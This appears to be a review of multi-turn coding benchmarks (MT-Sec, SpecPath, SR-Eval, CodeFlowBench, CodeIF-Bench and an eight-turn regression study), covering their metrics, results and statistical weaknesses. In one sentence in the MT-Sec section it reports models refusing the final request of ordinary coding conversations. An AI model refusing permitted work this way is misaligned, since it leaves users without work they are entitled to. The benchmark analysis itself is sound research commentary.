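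The agents sometimes put code in the wrong file or misused their tools, and these mistakes carried over into later turns. The test setup probably contributed, because a script automatically approved every action, whereas many coding agents can ask a person when they are uncertain. Rawal and colleagues report that this automation sometimes caused timeouts, such as when an agent tried to install unsupported software.

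The agents also had no access to the benchmark's tests, unlike Aider in the retry experiment described earlier. Coding agents have changed a lot since these 2025 versions, so the size of their disadvantage may be different now.

### What the final test can and cannot catch

Because MT-Sec tests only the final program, it can't distinguish a regression from a requirement that the model never met. If the final program accepts an insecure algorithm, a check to reject it may have worked at the second turn and disappeared at the third, or it may never have existed. Rawal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure the quality of the intermediate code, and they suggest adding tests for each turn.

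MT-Sec also tests adding a written security policy to the conversations, either at every turn or only at the last. In expansion, o4-mini scored 30.6% without the policy, 32.3% with it at every turn and 35.5% with it only at the last turn. The paper describes one clear case of code getting worse in a conversation where the policy came at every turn. The model's first program had a correct list of secure algorithms. The second reminder led the model to rewrite this code, which already satisfied the policy, so that it loaded the algorithms dynamically. The final program crashed because its list contained a name that didn't exist.

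Some failures are weak evidence that a model lost track of a requirement. In one task, a function must reject chat messages that exceed "established limits", but the prompt doesn't define those limits. In the one-prompt version, o3 treated very large messages as over the limit, as the tests required. In the conversation, it limited only the number of messages and failed. Models also sometimes refused the final request in a conversation, though they never refused the one-prompt version. Claude Sonnet 4 refused in 2.7% of cases, and each refusal counted as a failure.

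### Sixty requests for one research method

Much longer conversations show a similar pattern. Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When the Specification Emerges*, had Claude Code and Codex implement the methods of 20 machine learning papers, either from the complete paper or from about 60 requests that revealed the design gradually. A language model compared the final code with a list of 371 components, and a second measure recorded how much of the agents' earlier code the final system used. On the combined score, the complete paper gave better results for 16 of the 20 papers with Claude Code and 14 with Codex. With gradual requests, the share of earlier code in use fell from 0.30 to 0.15 for one agent and from 0.29 to 0.15 for the other. In one case an agent built a correct module early on, but the finished program bypassed it and left out one of its three required updates. The agents' own tests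 could miss such losses, passing even when the code departed from the design. However, by Yan and colleagues' own count, the requests explicitly stated only about two thirds of the components, and the agents had to infer most of the others. Some of the gap may therefore come from missing detail rather than the order in which the details arrived.

### SpecPath: several histories, one contract

In all these experiments, the model has to work out which requirements apply and also change a program it wrote before it knew all of them. *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the first difficulty by letting coding agents read the whole series of requests before writing any code. Each agent then started from a fresh copy of the project.

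They call the requirements in force at the end the final contract. Their five tasks come from real changes to open-source Python projects. In one, from the security tool Tracecat, a program looks up secrets such as passwords. The program must raise an error if a required secret is missing, but return a default value or nothing if an optional one is missing.

For each task, Wu and colleagues wrote several histories that lead to the same contract. With two rules for the shop function, an empty order costing 0 and 10% off orders of 100 or more, the five main histories might look like this:

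| History | What the agent reads before it starts |
|---|---|
| Direct | both rules, stated once |
| Duplicate | both rules, then both rules again |
| Split | the rule on empty orders, then the discount rule |
| Override | an older rule of 5% off, then a message that replaces it with the two final rules |
| Cancellation | both rules and a temporary third one, then a message that withdraws the third |

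Two further histories serve as controls. One rewords the direct request, and the other adds neutral messages to make it longer.

Two reviewers read the 25 main histories without the answer key and recovered the intended contract from every one. Four duplicate histories were ambiguous and had to be revised first, because repeating some of the rules could suggest that the others no longer applied. Wu and colleagues also checked that a reference solution passed the tests, and that the unchanged project and solutions with one requirement deliberately broken failed them.

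Seven models, including Qwen3.7-Max and GPT-5.4-Mini, each ran in two harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools. Three repeats of every combination made 1,470 runs. After losses to service failures, incomplete records and similar problems, 1,194 runs had a valid score.

### Equal averages, different failures

Final-contract realization is the share of runs in which the program passes every test of the final contract. Wu and colleagues calculate it for each task and average the results over the five tasks. It was 78.8% for the direct history and averaged 78.7% for the other four, so the way the user told the requirements made almost no difference on average.

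They argue that equal averages can hide a problem, because failures on some runs may cancel out gains on others. Their second measure, conditional path violation, compares matched runs. A block contains the five runs that share a task, a model, a harness and a repeat number, one for each main history. Among the blocks where the direct run succeeded, the measure counts those with at least one failure on another history:

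$$\text{CPV} = \frac{\text{blocks with a direct success and at least one other failure}}{\text{blocks with a direct success}}$$

Blocks where the direct run failed do not count, since the agent may simply have been unable to do the task. Of the 127 blocks with five valid scores, 100 had a direct success, and 35 of those failed on at least one other history. Averaging the five tasks equally gives 36.4%. The individual histories contributed as follows:

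| History | Final-contract realization | Failures among the 100 direct successes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 78.8% | none, by definition |
| Duplicate | 75.8% | 19 |
| Split | 77.7% | 11 |
| Override | 81.1% | 8 |
| Cancellation | 80.3% | 13 |

The last column adds up to more than 35 because some blocks failed on several histories. In one failure, on the Tracecat task, an agent that had succeeded on the direct history kept the old behaviour after reading the message that replaced it.

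### Could chance explain the 35?

Coding agents don't give the same answer every time, even to identical prompts. Suppose that an agent which has solved a task once would fail one rerun in ten purely by chance. The probability of at least one failure in four reruns is then

$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$$

That is almost exactly the observed 35%, with no effect from the histories at all.

One in ten is a plausible rate. The four columns of reruns contain 51 failures in 400 runs, or about 13%. The direct history failed in 21% of all runs, so if every agent had the same chance of success on every task, a direct success would fail 21% of the time when repeated. The real rate must be lower to the extent that some agents almost always solve some tasks and others almost never do, but it could easily be around 13%. Random variation would also fit the equal averages, because it turns successes into failures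 about as often as failures into successes.

The differences between histories don't suggest that changed requirements cause trouble either. The duplicate history, which only repeats the same rules and so is closest to a plain rerun, had the most failures. Override had the fewest, although the agent has to ignore an outdated rule in it. With these numbers the ranking could be due to chance, and Wu and colleagues found that it changed from one repeat to the next.

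The study lacks a baseline made from repeated direct runs. The rewording and length controls do not provide one, because the paper compares only their average success with that of the direct history. Wu and colleagues ran every history three times, so they could use their data to measure how often a direct success in one run became a failure in another. If that happened in about 13% of cases, the histories would have had no measurable effect.

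Time limits also add variation, because a run that took longer than 20 minutes counted as a failure. When Wu and colleagues repeated 41 timed-out runs with twice the time, 26 of the 32 with valid scores succeeded. Some of the 35 blocks may therefore include an agent that understood the contract but ran out of time.

Wu and colleagues concede much of this. They state that separate runs vary randomly even under fixed settings, that their results don't identify a cause, and that five tasks can't show how common the problem is. They also note that only 127 of 210 planned blocks were complete, with service failures concentrated in two of the models. They still conclude that the way a contract is presented can change which runs succeed. The 35% figure doesn't establish this, though individual cases such as Tracecat make it believable.

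### Reading a specification and maintaining code

SpecPath's firmer result is that replaced and withdrawn requirements did not noticeably lower agents' average success rate when the agents read a complete history before starting. With only five tasks, a difference of several points could have gone undetected, but a loss as large as the 21 points that Laban and colleagues found on code would probably have shown up.

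One likely reason for the difference is that the SpecPath agents had no earlier code to revise. When the shop replaces its discount with free delivery, an agent that reads both messages before writing any code only has to understand that the discount no longer applies. An agent that has already built the discount must also find and remove every use of it, perhaps in the receipt and the refund function as well as the total, without breaking anything else. An agent can therefore understand a changing specification correctly and still be poor at maintaining code.

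Comparing separate studies can't settle this, because SpecPath used newer models, a different kind of task and agents that could run their code. The controls within the two older studies are more convincing. In both, models did much better when given the same requirements in one prompt than after a conversation in which they had already written answers. In the FeatureLoop benchmark, though, step-by-step requests raised success. The outcome may depend on whether each request gives the model a clear next step or reveals that its last program was based on a wrong guess.

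## SR-Eval and CodeFlowBench: a new requirement at every turn

MT-Sec tests only the final program, while SR-Eval and CodeFlowBench run tests after every turn. Both start from finished programming tasks and split them into turns automatically, which takes much less work than writing conversations by hand. Each request in SR-Eval changes or extends the same program, and each request in CodeFlowBench is for a new function that builds on earlier ones.

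### How SR-Eval splits a task

Most real conversations between developers and coding assistants are private, so *SR-Eval* (Zhan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) builds its multi-turn tasks from the complete task descriptions in existing benchmarks. It gives one open model, Qwen3-235B, three roles. The decomposer splits a description into a core requirement and several additions. The evaluator checks that each requirement is realistic, testable and different from the others, and that together they amount to the original task. If any check fails, it sends comments back and the decomposer tries again. The analyzer then orders the additions so that each comes after those it depends on. Zhan and colleagues manually revised the tasks that still failed after several attempts.

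The result is 443 tasks with two to five turns each, 1,857 turns in all:

| | Tasks | Turns | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function-level, Python | 142 | 560 | BigCodeBench-Hard |
| Function-level, Java | 172 | 788 | AutoCodeBench |
| Repository-level, Python | 89 | 377 | 41 projects |
| Repository-level, Java | 40 | 132 | 5 projects |

In a repository-level task, the model writes one function inside an existing project and receives the code around it. For the Python tasks, Zhan and colleagues left out functions that depend on other files, so these tasks don't test whether a model can navigate a large project. They also removed 24 Python tasks that at least one of three models could solve without the surrounding code, because the solutions were probably in those models' training data.

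### Tests that must fail on the old code

For each turn, Claude Sonnet 4 writes a reference program and a set of tests, which then go through three checks. The reference program must pass the tests. From the second turn on, the previous turn's reference program must fail them, because otherwise the tests would miss the new requirement. Finally, a language model checks whether the tests require anything that isn't in the request, such as a particular error message. It can send the tests back for revision or flag the request for a person to clarify.

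For the shop's discount, a test that `[60, 60]` gives 108 would satisfy the second check, because the earlier program returns 120. A test on an empty order would not satisfy it alone, because the earlier program already returns 0. The set may contain both tests, but the procedure does not require the test of old behaviour.

The scores suggest that SR-Eval does not rerun tests from earlier turns. On the function-level Python tasks, all 11 models scored higher on the second turn than on the first, even when they continued from their own code. DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning rose from 46.5% to 59.2%. If the second turn had included the first turn's tests, the model would have had to repair its first answer in at least 12.7% of the tasks, without any error message.

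Zhan and colleagues tested the checks by removing them. Qwen3-Coder's average score on function-level Python rose from 52.3% to 65.6% without the second and third checks, but only to 54.8% without the third alone, so the second check, which requires tests to fail on old code, accounted for most of the rise. On Java, removing both raised the score by less than 2 points. Unfair tests can lower scores as well as better ones, but Zhan and colleagues treat lower scores as a sign of better tests. It is reassuring that three developers who reviewed 80 tasks gave the tests an average of 4.7 out of 5. Still, the function-level reference programs only have to pass tests that Claude also wrote, because Claude did not receive the original solutions or tests for these tasks.

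### Accuracy per turn and complete tasks

SR-Eval scores each turn separately and then combines the results in two ways. With *K* as the largest number of turns:

$$\text{Acc}^{(k)} = \frac{\text{tasks passed at turn } k}{\text{tasks that have a turn } k} \qquad \text{Average accuracy} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{Acc}^{(k)}$$

$$\text{Completion rate} = \frac{\text{tasks passed at every turn}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

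Suppose a model works on three tasks, one of which has only two turns:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | pass | pass | pass | yes |
| Task B | pass | fail | pass | no |
| Task C | fail | pass | none | no |
| Accuracy | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/2 | 1/3 |

The average accuracy is (0.67 + 0.67 + 1) / 3 = 0.78, and the completion rate is 0.33. Task B can pass its third turn after failing its second because the run continues after a failure.

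The average gives every turn number equal weight, no matter how few tasks reach it. Only 4 of the 40 repository-level Java tasks have a fifth turn, so the four answers at that turn count as much as the 40 answers at the first.

### Continuing from the model's own code or from a reference

In the basic setting, the model continues from its own earlier answers. In the golden setting, the conversation contains the reference program for each earlier turn instead, as if a developer had corrected the code before making the next request. Here are the results in percent for Qwen3-Coder, the 480-billion-parameter version, which had the highest average on function-level Java in both settings:

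| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function, Python, own code | 57.0 | 62.0 | 47.2 | 48.0 | 47.1 | 52.3 | 19.7 |
| Function, Python, reference | 59.2 | 71.8 | 66.2 | 64.0 | 73.5 | 66.9 | 22.5 |
| Function, Java, own code | 70.9 | 59.3 | 55.2 | 49.1 | 47.7 | 56.5 | 19.2 |
| Function, Java, reference | 70.3 | 69.2 | 70.3 | 65.6 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 22.1 |
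| Repository, Python, own code | 21.3 | 34.8 | 29.2 | 43.5 | 20.0 | 29.8 | 2.2 |
| Repository, Python, reference | 25.8 | 52.8 | 38.2 | 63.5 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 4.5 |
| Repository, Java, own code | 40.0 | 30.0 | 30.3 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 22.7 | 15.0 |
| Repository, Java, reference | 40.0 | 40.0 | 69.7 | 93.3 | 75.0 | 63.6 | 20.0 |

No model completed more than 22.7% of the tasks in any of the four groups when it worked from its own code. On repository-level Python, GPT-5-mini did best, completing 6.7%. The models are from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

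The first turn is identical in the two settings, so any difference there is noise. The noise is sometimes large. DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning scored 46.5% in one run of the function-level Python tasks and 52.1% in the other. Zhan and colleagues found only that reasoning didn't consistently help, and the noise supports their caution. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.9 points higher without reasoning on these tasks, but that gap is too small to show that reasoning does harm.

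Reference code raised the averages much more than the completion rates, mainly because a task still fails if any one turn fails. A model with a two-thirds chance of passing each turn would complete only about 20% of four-turn tasks if the turns were independent. The large gap on repository-level Java is partly due to the averaging method. With every turn weighted equally, Qwen3-Coder passed 30% of turns with its own code and 55% with the reference code, a difference of 24 points instead of 41.

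### What changing the prompt did

The results so far come from prompts that contained the full conversation. Zhan and colleagues also tried a prompt with only the latest code and the new request, and another with all the requests so far but no code. For Qwen3-Coder, each cell gives average accuracy and then completion rate, in percent:

| | Full conversation | Latest code and request | All requests, no code |
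|---|---|---|---|
| Function, Python | 52.3 / 19.7 | 51.2 / 21.1 | 51.0 / 13.4 |
| Function, Java | 56.5 / 19.2 | 58.2 / 22.7 | 58.0 / 20.9 |
| Repository, Python | 29.8 / 2.2 | 32.2 / 3.4 | 33.0 / 4.5 |
| Repository, Java | 22.7 / 15.0 | 28.8 / 32.5 | 11.7 / 0.0 |

Sending only the latest code more than doubled the completion rate on repository-level Java, though only from 6 tasks to 13. It also cut token use on function-level Python by 30%. But on repository-level Python, the small model gpt-oss-20b's average fell from 29.9% to 19.5%, and it completed no tasks.

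The last column shows that on function-level tasks, a model that started afresh from the list of requests had about the same average accuracy as one that continued from its own code. This casts doubt on Zhan and colleagues' explanation that much of the gap between the two settings comes from errors that build up in the model's own code. Its own code was no worse than no code, so the reference must have helped in some other way. It may have shown the model details such as return formats, which the tests probably shared because Claude wrote the reference and the tests together.

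This seems to conflict with MT-Sec, where models wrote much better programs when they received the same requests in a single prompt rather than over a conversation. The tests may explain the difference. MT-Sec's final tests cover the whole task, while SR-Eval's focus on the newest request and could miss much of the damage a model does to its older code.

### How CodeFlowBench turns functions into turns

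*CodeFlowBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits programs into their functions. Most of the tasks come from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. DeepSeek-R1 rewrites each official solution as a Python program made of separate functions, and the benchmark keeps only the programs that pass the website's own judge. Software then parses each program to find which functions call which, and places each function after the ones it needs. DeepSeek-V3 describes each function in words. To get tests for the helper functions, the software runs the whole program on public test inputs and records each function's inputs and outputs.

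A second part applies the same method to code from GitHub projects. One task comes from mitmproxy, a tool for inspecting web traffic, and has three turns:

| Turn | Function | Example test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `default_port` finds the usual port for a type of address | `http` gives 80 |
| 2 | `hostport` adds the port to the host name if it isn't the usual one | `http`, `foo.com`, 99 gives `foo.com:99` |
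| 3 | `unparse` builds the full address | `https`, `foo.com`, 443 gives `https://foo.com` |

At each turn in CodeFlowBench, the model receives the overall problem, a description of the new function, and its own earlier functions. It writes only the new function. The requirements never change, and the model knows the final goal from the start, so the benchmark tests whether a model can build on its earlier work but not whether it can revise that work.

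The contest part has 5,258 problems, and the main experiments use 1,000 of them. The GitHub part has only about 130, and more than 40% of those have a single turn. Wang and colleagues presented the benchmark in July 2026 at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference.

### Scoring partial progress by depth

A run stops at the first function that fails its tests, and a problem counts as solved only if every function passes. To give credit for partial progress, Wang and colleagues also measure pass depth. Functions that call no others form the lowest level, and the main function is at the top. If a problem has *D* levels and *d* of them are unfinished when the model fails, then

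$$\text{Pass depth} = D - d$$

In the mitmproxy task, a model that gets the first two functions right and the third wrong has a pass depth of 3 − 1 = 2. Average pass depth is the mean of this score over all problems. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.63 on contest problems with three levels and 1.63 on those with four, although only 24 problems had four levels.

A second measure, dependency structure complexity, describes the shape of a problem as the number of turns divided by the number of levels. It is 3/3 = 1 for the mitmproxy chain and 3/2 = 1.5 for a main function that calls two independent helpers. Gemini 3 Flash solved 54% of the multi-turn problems with a value of 1 and 5% of those in the highest group. Branching may not be the cause, since problems with higher values also tend to have more functions and be harder.

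### Why the multi-turn scores are lower

For comparison, Wang and colleagues had the models write all the functions of a problem in one answer. Every model did better that way. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| | Contest, one-shot | Contest, multi-turn | GitHub, one-shot | GitHub, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.5 | 48.4 | 56.7 | 33.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.9 | 31.6 | 56.7 | 33.1 |
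| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.1 | 20.5 | 52.0 | 29.4 |
| GPT-5 | 37.6 | 26.5 | 48.8 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 26.0 | 11.6 | 42.5 | 23.6 |

Wang and colleagues interpret the gap as a weakness in building code step by step, but the two settings have different standards. The one-shot prompt states that only the final function will be tested, whereas in the multi-turn setting each helper must also match the recorded outputs exactly.

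One published failure shows how strict testing at each turn can be. A helper function had to return two lists of greatest common divisors. The expected lists end with extra zeros that the printed description doesn't mention. Wang and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V3's failure to a missing import, but even with the import, its first list would have had one zero too many. In a one-shot answer, the extra zero would do no harm as long as the model's other functions used the list consistently. The gap between multi-turn and one-shot scores therefore can't cleanly measure how much the extra turns hurt performance.

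Errors that carry over from one turn to the next seem to explain few of the models' failures. In a trial with 100 problems, Wang and colleagues replaced each failed function with a correct one and let the model continue. The average number of functions solved per problem rose from 1.19 to 1.35 for Gemini 3 and from 0.80 to 0.87 for GPT-5. They conclude that a model that fails an easy helper usually can't write the harder functions either.

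### CodeIF-Bench: instructions that accumulate

*CodeIF-Bench* (2025) has 122 Python tasks and 879 further instructions of nine types, such as handling an edge case, raising a specified error or following a style guide. At each round, it merges the tests from all the rounds so far. The small model Qwen-Coder-7B solved 45.7% of the original tasks but scored 19.3% in the multi-round setting. Training it on single-turn examples raised its score on the original tasks to 52.8% but left its multi-round score almost unchanged, at 19.0%. A lower multi-round score doesn't prove that a model forgets instructions, because merged tests are harder to pass.

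### Do these benchmarks test only the newest request?

Ma and colleagues, whose later study reran old tests over eight turns, write that most multi-turn code benchmarks score each turn with tests for the current request alone. Among the benchmarks they discuss are MT-Sec, CodeIF-Bench and CodeFlowBench. The claim fits some designs better than others:

| | When tests run | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
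| SR-Eval | every turn | the newest request, with older behaviour only by chance |
| CodeFlowBench | every turn | the new function, and earlier ones only through its calls to them |
| CodeIF-Bench | every round | all instructions so far |
| MT-Sec | after the last turn | the whole task |

The claim is wrong about CodeIF-Bench and doesn't describe MT-Sec. It is right about CodeFlowBench, but the omission matters little there because the model doesn't rewrite its earlier functions. The criticism applies best to SR-Eval, which Ma and colleagues don't mention, because the model rewrites its own working code and a regression can go unnoticed.

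CodeIF-Bench's merged tests don't identify regressions on their own, though. That requires comparing the result of each test with its result at earlier turns.

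## The eight-turn regression study and CodeChat-Eval: testing old behaviour after each request

In a July 2026 study, Ma and colleagues applied the same eight requests to every task and reran the original tests after each one. CodeChat-Eval, published a month earlier, also reruns the original tests, but its follow-up requests should leave the program's behaviour unchanged.

### The same eight requests for every task

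Ma and colleagues used 542 short Python exercises, 164 from HumanEval and 378 from MBPP, in versions with many extra tests. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, had shown that the original tests were too few. One HumanEval task asks for the elements common to two lists, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's answer sorted the elements and then turned the list back into a set, which has no order, yet it passed the original tests. Liu and colleagues raised the average number of tests per HumanEval task from fewer than 10 to 764. Large test sets are especially useful for finding regressions, because a model can, without losing points, break any behaviour that the tests don't cover.

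Each exercise becomes the first turn of a conversation, and seven fixed types of request follow:

| Turn | Request |
|---|---|
| 1 | Write the function |
| 2 | Add error handling that rejects bad input but still accepts everything that was valid before |
| 3 | Accept numbers written as text, such as `"12"`, and convert them |
| 4 | Add caching, which stores results so that repeated calls are faster |
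| 5 | Extend what the function can do |
| 6 | Restructure the function into a class |
| 7 | Make non-functional improvements, which concern how the program runs rather than what it computes |
| 8 | Optimise the algorithm |

The model's input includes every earlier request and its own earlier answers. It returns the full program each time, with randomness turned off. Six models each worked through all the tasks once, giving 26,016 answers in total.

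The original tests call a function directly, which no longer works once the function belongs to a class. From the sixth turn on, a script therefore adds a line that creates an object and turns each function call into a method call. The expected results stay the same. For the shop function, the change would look like this:

```python
# Turns 1 to 5
assert order_total([10, 5]) == 15

# Turns 6 to 8
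calculator = OrderCalculator()
assert calculator.order_total([10, 5]) == 15
```

This step could have failed correct programs, for instance if a model organised its class in an unexpected way. That probably happened rarely, because at the sixth turn GPT-4o's average score fell by only 0.2 points and DeepSeek-V3's did not change.

### Pass rate, degradation and survival

The main measure is the regression pass rate, the share of a task's original tests that pass at turn *t*. If *n* is the number of tests and *p<sub>t</sub>* is the number that pass, then

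$$\text{RPR}_t = \frac{p_t}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{Degradation} = \text{RPR}_8 - \text{RPR}_1$$

Suppose a model works on four tasks with ten tests each:

| | Tests passed at turn 1 | Tests passed at turn 8 | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Task B | 10 | 6 | −40 points |
| Task C | 10 | 0 | −100 points |
| Task D | 8 | 9 | +10 points |
| Average pass rate | 95% | 62.5% | −32.5 points |

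The degradation rate is the share of tasks that end with a lower score than they began with, here two out of four, or 50%. The survival rate is the share of tasks that still pass at least half of their tests, counting only those that passed every test at the first turn. Tasks A and B survive and task C does not, so the rate is two out of three, or 67%.

Survival is a lenient standard, since task B counts as a survivor despite four broken tests. Degradation compares only the first and last turns, so it misses any loss that the model repairs in between.

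### How much the models lost

All six models finished with a lower average pass rate than they started with, and between 40% and 73% of tasks lost working behaviour, depending on the model. These are the average regression pass rates in percent:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 6 | Turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.2 | 79.9 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.9 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.6 | 81.3 | 80.4 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 75.8 |
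| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 84.5 | 75.4 | 63.5 | 62.4 | 61.8 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.7 | 62.8 | 49.5 | 59.3 | 66.5 | 57.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 77.5 | 71.3 | 24.7 | 47.6 | 56.8 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1 | 63.0 | 49.5 | 47.8 | 47.4 | 31.6 |

For five of the six models, the largest single loss came at the second or third turn, when the request was for validation or a new type of input. GPT-4o lost 17.8 points in total, 14.3 of them at these two turns. Llama-3.1-8B also lost heavily there, but its largest drop, 16.1 points, came at the last turn, when it had to optimise the algorithm.

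Many of the regressions were partial. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each solved more than 400 tasks perfectly at the first turn. By the eighth, 46 to 48% of those programs failed at least one test, but only 2 to 3% failed all of them. For Llama-3.1-8B, 82% of the initially perfect programs failed at least one test and 34% failed all of them. Scores fell more on harder tasks. DeepSeek-V3 dropped about 20 points on tasks whose reference solution has nine or more lines, and about 11 points on those with one to three.

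Two of the models Ma and colleagues tested recovered for several turns after a drop, although they write that no model shows sustained recovery. The DeepSeek-R1 model fell to 24.7% at the third turn and climbed to 56.8% by the sixth, and Qwen3-32B rose from 49.5% to 66.5% over the same turns.

These swings may come partly from how the software finds the program in a model's answer. It takes the last block of Python code, or the entire answer if there is no such block. Both models can write long passages of reasoning before they answer, so the software could test an unfinished answer as if it were code. Their first programs averaged 43 and 50 lines, compared with 8 to 18 for the other four models. At the third turn, the average for the DeepSeek-R1 model jumped from 47 lines to 175. The results for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are more trustworthy because their programs grew steadily and their scores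 did not swing this way.

All six models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025 and are far behind the models of late 2026. Ma and colleagues also ran compressed versions of the four open models that fit on one graphics card, and compression can lower quality. The pattern of losses is more likely than the percentages to carry over to current models.

### What the annotators found in 384 failures

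Four of the researchers independently labelled the 384 failed answers, using the latest request, the last correct program, the failing program and the error messages. All four agreed on 277 cases, and a senior researcher decided the 42 that had no majority.

| Label | Fault in the code | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Over-guarding | New validation rejects input that should be valid | 28.6% |
| Semantic collision | New logic contradicts old logic and gives wrong results | 26.6% |
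| Context loss | The code drops or overwrites an earlier constraint | 16.4% |
| Baseline failure | The first answer was already wrong | 12.5% |
| Complexity collapse | The program has become so complex that it is cut off or has syntax errors | 9.9% |
| Partial recall | The structure survives but internal details are lost | 4.7% |
| Three rarer types | | 1.3% |

Ma and colleagues attribute 55.7% of failures to conflicts between new and old code, a category that combines over-guarding, semantic collision and two of the rare types. They attribute another 21.1% to lost context, which combines context loss and partial recall. Excluding the baseline failures, which aren't regressions, raises these shares to 64% and 24%.

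The task about common elements shows how over-guarding happens. A correct solution fits on one line:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    return sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
```

A model that has to add validation might then write this:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    if not l1 or not l2:
        raise ValueError("both lists must contain elements")
    return sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
```

The second version fails one of the original tests, even though the new check looks sensible and the old logic is intact. The test compares `[4, 3, 2, 8]` with an empty list and expects an empty list back, but the second version raises an error.

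A developer might not call every case of over-guarding a mistake, since in some the model may have made a reasonable guess that the tests contradict. Liu and colleagues point out that task descriptions in these collections are often vague about which inputs are valid and how a function should handle errors. An instruction to keep accepting valid input helps only if the model can identify which inputs are valid.

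The labels also describe faults in the code, which may not reveal why the model made them. If a model writes code that rejects empty lists, it could have overlooked the conflict or forgotten that empty lists were allowed. Either mistake would produce the same line of code, so the 55.7% is better evidence about what to look for in a program than about whether models forget.

Another problem is that the sample counts failing answers, and one fault can cause several. If a model adds a bad check at the second turn and never removes it, all seven remaining answers fail. The 48 baseline failures are exactly an eighth of the sample and occur only at the first turn, which suggests that Ma and colleagues drew the same number of answers from each of the eight turns. Of the 110 over-guarding cases, 51 come from the fourth turn or later, after the requests for validation and new input types. Many of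 these probably come from old checks still in the code. The percentages therefore depend on both how often a fault arises and how long it lasts.

### Failures in real conversations

Requests in real conversations are less uniform. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Interaction Smells in Multi-Turn Human-LLM Collaborative Code Generation*, labelled problems in 378 programming conversations between users and chatbots, mostly early versions of ChatGPT or similar models. The most common label, at 38.35%, was for omitting something that an earlier instruction required. Broken functionality came second, at 28.63%.

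In one conversation, a user asked for a program that sends an HTML email through a proxy, a server that relays network traffic. The proxy part didn't work, so the user asked for a fix. The model rewrote the connection code, still incorrectly, and also replaced the HTML email with plain text. Rerunning a test for HTML formatting would have caught this regression.

Another user got a plan for predicting house prices that included a step for cleaning the data. When the user asked for the code, the model left that step out. A regression test would not have caught this omission, because nothing that worked before had stopped working.

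Ma and colleagues' sample leaves out such omissions unless they also break the original function, which largely explains the difference between the two studies. Zhang and colleagues also ran six newer models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-4 as a simulated user. Omission was again the most common label for all six. The share for broken functionality varied widely by model, from 8.65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 55.17% for Qwen2.5-32B.

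### Restating the requirements

Ma and colleagues tried two remedies on DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B. The simpler one, Snowball Recap, starts each new request with a reminder that all earlier requirements must still hold, followed by a summary of earlier requests. The other, Verification Gate, runs the tests after each turn and can send the model back to an earlier version. The table gives average regression pass rates and the share of tasks that lost behaviour, all in percent:

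| | DeepSeek-V3, turn 1 | Turn 8 | Tasks with losses | Llama-3.1-8B, turn 1 | Turn 8 | Tasks with losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 87.6 | 75.8 | 43.2 | 76.1 | 31.6 | 72.9 |
| Recap | 91.2 | 80.1 | 36.7 | 76.1 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Gate | 91.1 | 87.9 | 12.5 | 76.1 | 47.3 | 54.8 |
| Both | 90.5 | 87.0 | 13.8 | 76.1 | 42.3 | 59.4 |

The recap made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V3's average loss, which was 11.1 points with the recap and 11.8 without it. The run with the recap finished 4.3 points higher, but it was already 3.6 points ahead at the first turn, before the recap had begun, because the model's online service doesn't always return the same answer to the same prompt. Fewer tasks lost behaviour with the recap, though, and Llama-3.1-8B gained 4.2 points from an identical start.

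Ma and colleagues take the small effect as a sign that forgetting is not the main problem, but the recap is a weak test of that idea. Their example recap, from the fourth turn, repeats the requests for validation and text input but omits the original description of the function. Since the tests check only the original function, the model gets no specific reminder of the behaviour being tested.

A more careful reminder also had a modest effect. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o keep a list of requirements, drop those that later messages had replaced, and check each new request against the list before the model wrote any code. Task completion improved by up to 6.67%.

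### Checking and rolling back

Verification Gate works in four steps:

1. After each turn from the second on, software runs the original tests on the new program.
2. If the pass rate is lower than at the previous turn and an earlier program passed, the software rejects the new one.
3. The model receives the number of failed tests, the last passing program and the current request, and gets one more attempt.
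4. The software keeps the second attempt if it passes at least as many tests as the rejected program. Otherwise it keeps the rejected one.

With the gate, DeepSeek-V3 lost 3.2 points over the conversation, and the share of its tasks with losses fell from 43.2% to 12.5%. Llama-3.1-8B also improved, but it still lost 28.8 points and triggered the gate about twice as often as DeepSeek-V3 (2.29 times per task, compared with 1.08). Adding the recap to the gate didn't help either model.

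The gate uses the same tests that decide the final score. Whenever it intervenes, it keeps whichever of two attempts does better on those tests, so it can't immediately lower the score. Some of the gain would probably appear if the model just answered twice and the software picked the better answer, but Ma and colleagues did not run that comparison.

A fairer trial would give the gate half of the tests and score the model on the other half. This would have been practical, since many tasks have hundreds of tests. Without such a trial, the 87.9% measures how well the gate protects behaviour its tests cover, but gives little evidence about behaviour they miss.

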